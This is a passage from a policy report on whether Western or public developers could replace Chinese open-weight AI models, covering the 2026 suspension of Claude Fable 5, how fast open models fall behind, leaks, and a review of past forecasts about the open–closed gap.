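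Nvidia's models are not close to the frontier. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, published in August 2026 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, ranked the open models of Nvidia, Meta and Google behind the Chinese ones in coding, agentic tasks and general intelligence. The first Nemotron 4 model, Super, is due in early 2027, close to the March deadline. Nvidia advertises "frontier accuracy" but stresses speed and efficiency, and Super was the middle size in earlier Nemotron families. A model designed for efficiency probably won't beat one as large as Kimi.

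Nvidia could train a much larger model. But OpenAI and other closed developers are among its best chip customers, and a free model as good as theirs would compete with them.

### American start-ups

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has come closest to the frontier. On 15 July 2026 it published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The Atlantic Council called it the strongest open-weight model from a Western lab at the time, but behind the Chinese flagships. A closed model had reached the level of one of those flagships, GLM-5.2, in early March. If Inkling was weaker than GLM-5.2, it was more than four months behind closed models at launch, and perhaps more than six.

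Reflection AI, which presented itself as America's open frontier lab, raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion, according to State of AI, an annual review of the field (unrelated to the OpenRouter study of the same name). At the rate MiniMax spent on research in the first half of 2026, $2 billion would last about three years. It might run out sooner at Reflection, which has to catch up first.

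Nvidia invested in both of these start-ups, so they are less independent of it than they look. A new Nvidia chief executive who lost interest in open models could weaken several of the replacements at once. Investors might also want either start-up to sell its best model instead of publishing the weights once the model was good enough, as happened at older labs.

### Non-profit and public developers

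The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models with their training data and code. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, about $30 million a year. MiniMax spends roughly twenty times as much on research and is still behind the frontier. Olmo 3, released that November, has 32 billion weights. It did well against open models of its size, but Ai2 designed it for research rather than to compete with the largest models.

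Switzerland's Apertus is the best-known public model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, with versions of up to 70 billion weights. They trained the largest on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, but Apertus performed more like the Llama models of 2024. Its developers also had different aims, using only openly available data, respecting website owners' objections to training and covering more than a thousand languages. Still, a public project can obtain enough computing power for one large training run and remain far from the frontier. To catch up, it would also need many experiments, extensive training on coding and agentic tasks, and a new model every few months.

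OpenEuroLLM, a joint project of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million. MiniMax spends more than that on research in an average month, although the European project also gets time on public supercomputers.

Many other government projects adapt existing models. Consensus Drift describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which involve large language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 build on a published model and 4 do both. The 23 that use a published model would lose a source of new base models if publication stopped.

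The table compares the candidates. The last column is a rough judgment, because few of these models appear in the main measurements of the lag.

| Developer | Money | Leading open model | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Profits from chips | Nemotron 3.5; Nemotron 4 due in early 2027 | Behind the Chinese flagships |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Venture capital | Inkling (July 2026) | Over four months at launch |
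| Mistral | Venture capital and sales | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Behind the Chinese flagships |
| Ai2 | About $30 million a year from one grant | Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Over a year |
| Swiss consortium | Public funds and a public supercomputer | Apertus (September 2025) | Over a year |

### The fear of being cut off

Governments and companies might pay for a replacement because they worry about depending on a service that someone else can withdraw. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' production use of language models through APIs. It warns that a price change, an outage or a government order at one of these providers could disrupt every business that relies on it.

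The figure, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, is narrower than the article's summary makes it sound. It covers only American companies and dates from 2025, before the large rise in open-model use on routing services. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, one of the three providers, and the article's author works for Reflection. But even if the share has fallen since, many companies still depend on a few suppliers.

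The worry grew in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. ORF Middle East pointed out that foreign financial institutions could not compel an American company to give them access, even if their regulators thought they needed it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

That fear came true on 12 June, when the US order against foreign access led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version it had given to a small group of security partners. The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

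According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It complied with the directive but objected that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

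Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. The administration described the weakness as far more serious. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

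Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless requests more often. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

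The controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days, but they showed foreign customers that Washington could remove a commercial model overnight. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

### What buyers did next

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists the first reactions, which came from sellers of alternatives. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate".

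Graylin and Rosenwasser insist none of this was coincidence. That is believable for the advertising but not for the models, since Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. They also report that Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise came before the order, and low prices probably explain more of it than fear of Washington does. In late June, former US official Saif Khan predicted more modestly in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would prefer Chinese open weights "at least on the margin".

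Chinese weights only partly meet these buyers' needs. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that Europe would be swapping one dependency for another. Chatham House agrees that foreign open models still create dependence, though it considers them much better for middle powers than foreign closed ones. A government that has downloaded Qwen keeps its copy but relies on Alibaba for the next version.

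That reliance became more visible in October, when Beijing proposed export controls on AI. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an essay by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treated the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open weights. Three months earlier, CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) had argued that China would find openness and security harder to reconcile as its models approached the frontier. The draft offers automatic licences for open releases, so the shift may be small. But a country choosing a base model for the next decade has to consider that Beijing could withdraw those licences.

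American publishers may not be a safer source of weights. CNAS (2026) found in August that three-fifths of the foreign models used in government projects were American, and that Meta's Llama was still the most common. Meta last published a new Llama model in April 2025 and has since replaced Llama with Muse, so many of these projects depend on a discontinued model family.

So far, spending on AI independence has mostly gone to adapting and running existing models. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's Gemma for its national model because, in the words of a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report, "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Adapting a model is much cheaper than training a new one, but someone still has to supply the base model.

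Governments could afford to develop and publish a model together. MiniMax's research costs about $600 million a year, which ten countries could cover with $60 million each. But a country that paid nothing could download the model too. Each government therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and a stronger reason to fund its own companies or data centres, where the benefits stay in the country. This might change if the leading companies stopped publishing weights, because there would no longer be a free model to wait for. Even then, a new consortium would need time to hire researchers and secure chips, and frontier models would keep improving in the meantime.

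### How fast published weights age

If the leading companies stopped publishing weights, people could still run, fine-tune and host the models they already had. A company could train Kimi K3.1 Pro in new skills or connect it to a search engine to make up for its outdated knowledge. Llama's popularity with governments suggests that many uses would continue for years.

The models would quickly fall further behind the frontier, though. On Epoch AI's capability scale, the best closed models rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to at least 166 by late October 2026, or about 13 points a year. At that pace, a one-year stop would widen the existing gap by more than one and a half times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

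Task length gives another estimate. Mozilla calculated that in September closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. If the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and stays the same for open ones, the ratio after a year is 1.74 × 2^(12/5.5) ≈ 7.9. With a doubling time of 3.9 months, it is about 15. So if the last open model could manage a task that takes a skilled person four hours, a closed model a year later might manage one that takes four to seven and a half working days.

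DeepSeek's own models show the same pace, since the smallest model in its next family overtook V4-Pro within five months.

Fine-tuning would slow this decline but not stop it. Outsiders could train an old model on the answers of newer closed ones, as many developers do now, but Anthropic and OpenAI are making that harder. Outsiders would also be improving the same base model that everyone else had, while closed labs trained new base models with several times more compute each year.

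### Leaks and theft

People could also get new weights without the developer's consent. The best-known case is the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, which began with a link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept spreading. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer released software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" that performed nearly as well as Mistral's best closed model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer that had its own copy. If open release stopped, governments and banks that wanted control would ask closed developers to install models on their own machines, and the weights could leak from each installation.

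The size of a model's weights does little to prevent theft. A 1.4-terabyte file like Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 31 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. The developer's security staff might notice such a transfer, but a thief could spread it over weeks to make it less noticeable.

A leak of a new flagship model would bring the lag close to zero that day, but it would be a poor substitute for open release. Hosts and large companies couldn't lawfully build on stolen weights, so most of the benefit would go to individuals and criminals, and nobody could count on a successor. A government that stole a model would also have good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would give its rivals the same advantage.

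### Whether a replacement could stay within six months

A replacement would have to launch models close to the frontier and often enough that its lag at launch plus the time to its next release stays below about 183 days. A developer that launched each model 64 days behind, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, could wait 119 days between releases. A developer that launched 120 days behind would need a better model every nine weeks, and a developer with Ergo's lag would need one every six days.

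Ai2, Apertus and the existing European projects can't meet that condition with their current budgets. Thinking Machines or Reflection might, but only if they raise much more money and close most of the gap that Inkling left. Nvidia is the only candidate that could pay for the necessary runs from its own profits, but it would have to build a far larger model than it seems to be planning and replace it several times a year.

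If all the leading publishers stopped now, published models would probably fall more than six months behind in March 2027 and stay that far behind for at least the rest of the year. Nvidia, Mistral and the public projects would still release capable models that many customers would find good enough. A gradual withdrawal would give the replacements more time, especially if Amazon or Meta kept publishing while Nvidia or a group of governments built up a serious programme.

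## How good have forecasts about open models been?

Few forecasts about open models have been specific enough to check, and most of the confident ones were wrong. Pessimists expected open models to fall far behind or Chinese labs to stop releasing their weights, while optimists expected open models to take the lead. The most accurate forecasts have been cautious and looked only a few months ahead.

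### Predictions that the gap would grow

In April 2024 Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, advised the US government that open models might fall further behind closed ones (Withers, 2024, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*). Withers gave four reasons. Training a leading model would cost over $1 billion within a few years, which several labs couldn't afford, especially if they gave the result away. The leading labs had stopped explaining how they built their models. Good public text was running short, so the best models would depend more on private or synthetic data. And closed labs had begun to sell cheap, fast models, which weakened one of the main reasons to use open ones.

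Withers wrote only that open models' lag behind closed ones "may" grow, but it shrank. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in November 2024, according to Time, then measured an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It changed its method after the 2024 estimate, so the true fall may be smaller than these figures imply.

Costs and secrecy increased, as Withers expected, but other labs found ways around both. Epoch AI notes that several labs produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. Distillation also gave them training data they would otherwise have had to buy or create. Withers cited Mistral's decision to keep its new flagship closed as an example of the pressure on open developers. Three months later, Mistral released the weights of that model's successor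 for non-commercial use.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more confident in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the leading labs made nearly all the progress in training methods and no longer published it. He therefore expected "far more divergence" between closed and open models, and thought things would change fairly dramatically within a couple of years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a 2025 essay, quotes the passage on divergence.

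*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades this prediction "Wrong" because open models were three to six months behind by June 2026. Its author wrote much of the post with AI and runs the website that publishes the grades, but specified in advance what would change the verdict. One condition is a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of frontier models. That threshold is fair, since Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match GPT-4. The other is proof that much of open models' performance comes from distillation, followed by a lasting block on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to block distillation since September, so the grade could still change.

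How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the starting date and the tests. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had since grown to 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. The index that yaroslavvb uses shows the lag shrinking over roughly the same period. Aschenbrenner's prediction would look better if it were measured from early 2025 on private tests.

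### Predictions that China would close its models

After DeepSeek released R1, Dean Ball predicted that the company would soon stop publishing its frontier models: "I give it 12 months, max." *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) describes Ball as an architect of President Trump's AI strategy who now works at OpenAI. His deadline had passed by March 2026, and in April DeepSeek released V4, which CFR, an American think tank, noted was open like its earlier models.

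The prediction also became a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. One qualifying release was enough to settle *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?* against Ball. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who set up the question, accidentally started the window a year too early, so Manifold settled it in June 2025, after an update to R1 and about nine months before Ball's deadline. The result shows that DeepSeek was still publishing models that spring, and Ball had not predicted otherwise.

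ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, published soon after R1, described two ways DeepSeek's openness might end. Beijing might refuse to let anyone download a model that could help one person cut off a city's electricity. Or a large Chinese technology company might offer DeepSeek computing power and bring commercial pressure with it. ChinaTalk gave no date or probability, so nobody can score this as a forecast. DeepSeek has since raised billions of dollars, some of it from the government, and still publishes.

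In July 2026 Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, argued, much like Shen (2026), that China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approached the abilities of Claude Mythos. Seven weeks later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into attacks, and Beijing didn't stop the release. Ball's forecast allowed too little time, and those who warned about security did not say how much danger Beijing would accept for the benefits of open release.

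Gradient Flow made a more useful forecast that month. It advised businesses to stop assuming that every new model from Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek would come with weights, though it did not expect Chinese open models to disappear. It expected the first sign of change to be in how the labs released their next models, not a sudden ban. In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights, and there was no ban. That fits the forecast, but Alibaba may have had purely commercial reasons, so the forecast could still be wrong about the cause.

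### Predictions about openness in the West

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2023 that open models "will soon become unbeatable". The Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* would resolve YES if open models were clearly more powerful or cost-efficient than closed ones by the end of 2025, for example if they filled the leaderboards or attracted most business spending on running models. It resolved NO. Mark Zuckerberg was also too optimistic when he wrote in July 2024 that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry. Llama 4 disappointed, and Meta later replaced the Llama family.

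Epoch AI's researchers did better in November 2024, but partly by luck. Time reported their view that open models' year-long lag behind closed ones could shrink if Meta released Llama 4 openly, as was widely expected. Meta released it and the lag shrank, but mainly because of DeepSeek and other Chinese labs.

People who expected Meta to stay open were right for about a year. In 2025 *It Is Untenable* described Meta as "extremely ideologically committed" to publishing its models even as the risks grew, but in April 2026 Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. These forecasters had treated Meta's openness as a principle, when it depended partly on Meta not selling models. Anyone who concluded then that Meta had closed for good was also wrong within four months.

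After the release of gpt-oss, State of AI predicted that a major lab would return to publishing frontier models to please Washington. To clearly meet the prediction, a lab had to release, or commit to releasing, a frontier or near-frontier model and explicitly link it to American competitiveness or policy. Meta's promise to publish Muse Spark 1.2 probably qualifies. Zuckerberg called for American open models to be the best in the world, in what Fortune (2026) described as a coordinated media blitz. However, Muse Spark 1.2 may not have been close enough to the frontier.

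*2025 in AI predictions* records another success, or near-success. Will Brown, an AI researcher, expected at least five serious Western developers to be publishing "great open models" within a year. Google, Nvidia, Mistral, Meta and Thinking Machines all published models in 2026, but none matched the best Chinese ones, and Brown didn't define "great".

### Forecasts still open

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, has made the most precise standing forecast. In mid-2026 it gave a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be the sole leader of a major general ranking on at least 25% of days in 2027 (91 days), with ties counting as half-days. It put the chance of an open model briefly taking first place at 35–45%. These figures imply that an open model that reaches first place has roughly a one-in-three chance of staying there for 91 days in total. That may be too high, because FutureSearch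 also found that the typical leader lasts only about seven weeks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come second on the main index, which makes a brief lead look more likely, but the model did much worse on the harder version that replaced that index.

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked how far the best open model available in 2027 will lag behind closed models, measured from when a closed model first reached the same average score on a range of tests. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* reproduces his question, but the market has had only two traders, so its odds would mean little. Carlini thought the delay had been fairly steady at 24 months since GPT-2, and gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as the latest example. But those models came out only 16 months apart, so anyone who started from his figure started eight months too high. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's delay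 is about two months.

Some well-known scenarios give open models no role. One is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario led by Daniel Kokotajlo that describes the rapid arrival of superintelligence. In his reply to *It Is Untenable*, Kokotajlo wrote that a minor lab might release an open model as capable as the scenario's February 2027 model some time in 2028, a lag of 11 to 22 months. The scenario omits open models because he expected closed models to be so far ahead by then that the open one would hardly matter, not because he expected open releases to end. He added that he wasn't confident. His reasoning depends on how fast AI improves as well as on the lag, so a long record of four-month lags wouldn't refute it.

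Analysts disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. In March 2026 Ball told the newsletter Interconnects that it had widened and that the near future looked "bleak" for open models. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap did grow by a month that spring, but the strong open releases of the summer and autumn don't fit his bleak forecast. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

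Cloutier and colleagues found instead that open models took half as long to catch up in each new "era" of AI as in the one before. That result depends on which closed model marks the start of an era. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 but 6 months to match GPT-5.2, so the time nearly halved only if the era starts with Claude Opus 4.5.

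Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up" and to remain close behind only in coding (Interconnects). Kimi's results on public coding tests support his view of coding, but its weak score on Amazon's private software tasks suggests that open models may be further behind there than the public tests indicate.

### How definitions change the answer

Forecasts that seem to conflict often use different standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss met the terms of Accrue's *Will OpenAI release an open source model in 2025?* but not State of AI's standard for OpenAI's return to open models. Accrue required only a reasoning model or a language model as advanced as GPT-3, which was released five years earlier, while State of AI required a model close to the frontier.

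| Question | What counts as open | What the model must achieve | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on DeepSeek | Weights within three months of launch | DeepSeek's clear best, and plausibly at the frontier or a clear advance for open models | Settled as YES, June 2025 |
| Accrue, on OpenAI | Published weights | Any reasoning model, or GPT-3's level | gpt-oss met the terms |
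| State of AI, on a major lab | Weights published or promised, with a political reason | Frontier or near it | Meta probably met the terms |
| Manifold, on the lag | Anyone can download the model | Match a closed model's average score | Open until 2027 |
| FutureSearch, on first place | Open weights | Lead a major ranking for 91 days | 13% in mid-2026 |

The three-month allowance for publishing weights in the DeepSeek question can change whether a release counts. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after 71 days, when it was already selling better models. Under the same terms, that could still count as publishing its best model. A question that required weights on launch day would exclude both Muse Spark 1.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

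Questions based on a single test have a different weakness, because the gap on that test can narrow while closed models pull ahead elsewhere. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond be at most 7%?* uses a set of difficult science questions. A trader who compared Grok 4 with Kimi K2 found a gap of 11.1 points. But traders noticed that the answer would almost certainly be yes once both open and closed models approached full marks.

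Even a clear forecasting question needs a reliable source to settle it. Accrue relies on a consensus of credible reporting, but individual reports can be wrong. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) called Muse Glimmer "nearly identical" to Muse Spark, although Glimmer was a much smaller model distilled from Spark.

### What works, and how uncertain to be

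A forecast in late 2024 that open models' lag behind closed ones would stay the same would have been badly wrong, because the lag was about to fall from a year to a few months. The same assumption has done well since autumn 2025. Extending a trend has done worse. For example, Doubleword half-jokingly projected from a single index that the gap would vanish by 3 December. Its average across 18 tests stayed almost flat at just under five months, which was much closer to what happened.

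Forecasts based on motives have worked when they considered a lab's current business and its rivals, and failed when they relied on one fixed motive, such as Meta's principles or Beijing's desire for control. Rivals influenced OpenAI's return to open models, for example. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman said that without gpt-oss the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this "loomed large" in the decision.

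Labs also change their minds often. Ten labs have made at least one major shift towards or away from publishing their strongest language models. Counting one shift per lab, Alibaba, Baidu and Mistral later reversed theirs for a flagship model, and OpenAI, Google and Meta partly reversed theirs by publishing smaller or older models. xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have not reversed theirs so far. The count of six full or partial reversals out of ten is rough, since a lab can shift more than once, but it is a reason not to treat any announcement as permanent. The timing of reversals is even harder to predict, since Alibaba took three months and OpenAI took more than five years.

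Forecasts should be very uncertain because few developers publish open models, and especially because they could all stop for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five Chinese labs has a 20% chance of stopping open releases next year. If their decisions were independent, the chance of all five stopping would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if 5 of the 20 percentage points come from a possible government order to all five, the chance is at least 5%.

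Forecasters rarely allow for enough uncertainty. In his survey of AI predictions, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right. He considered the future of open models among the hardest subjects to predict. Some readers expected open models to catch up because closed ones were slowing down, while others expected rising costs to leave open models behind.

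A reasonable 90% range for the lag in December 2027 is about one month to a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind at launch, so one more strong release could bring the lag close to the lower end. The range excludes the worst case, in which the leading publishers stop publishing now, nobody replaces them, and the lag reaches about 15 months by then.
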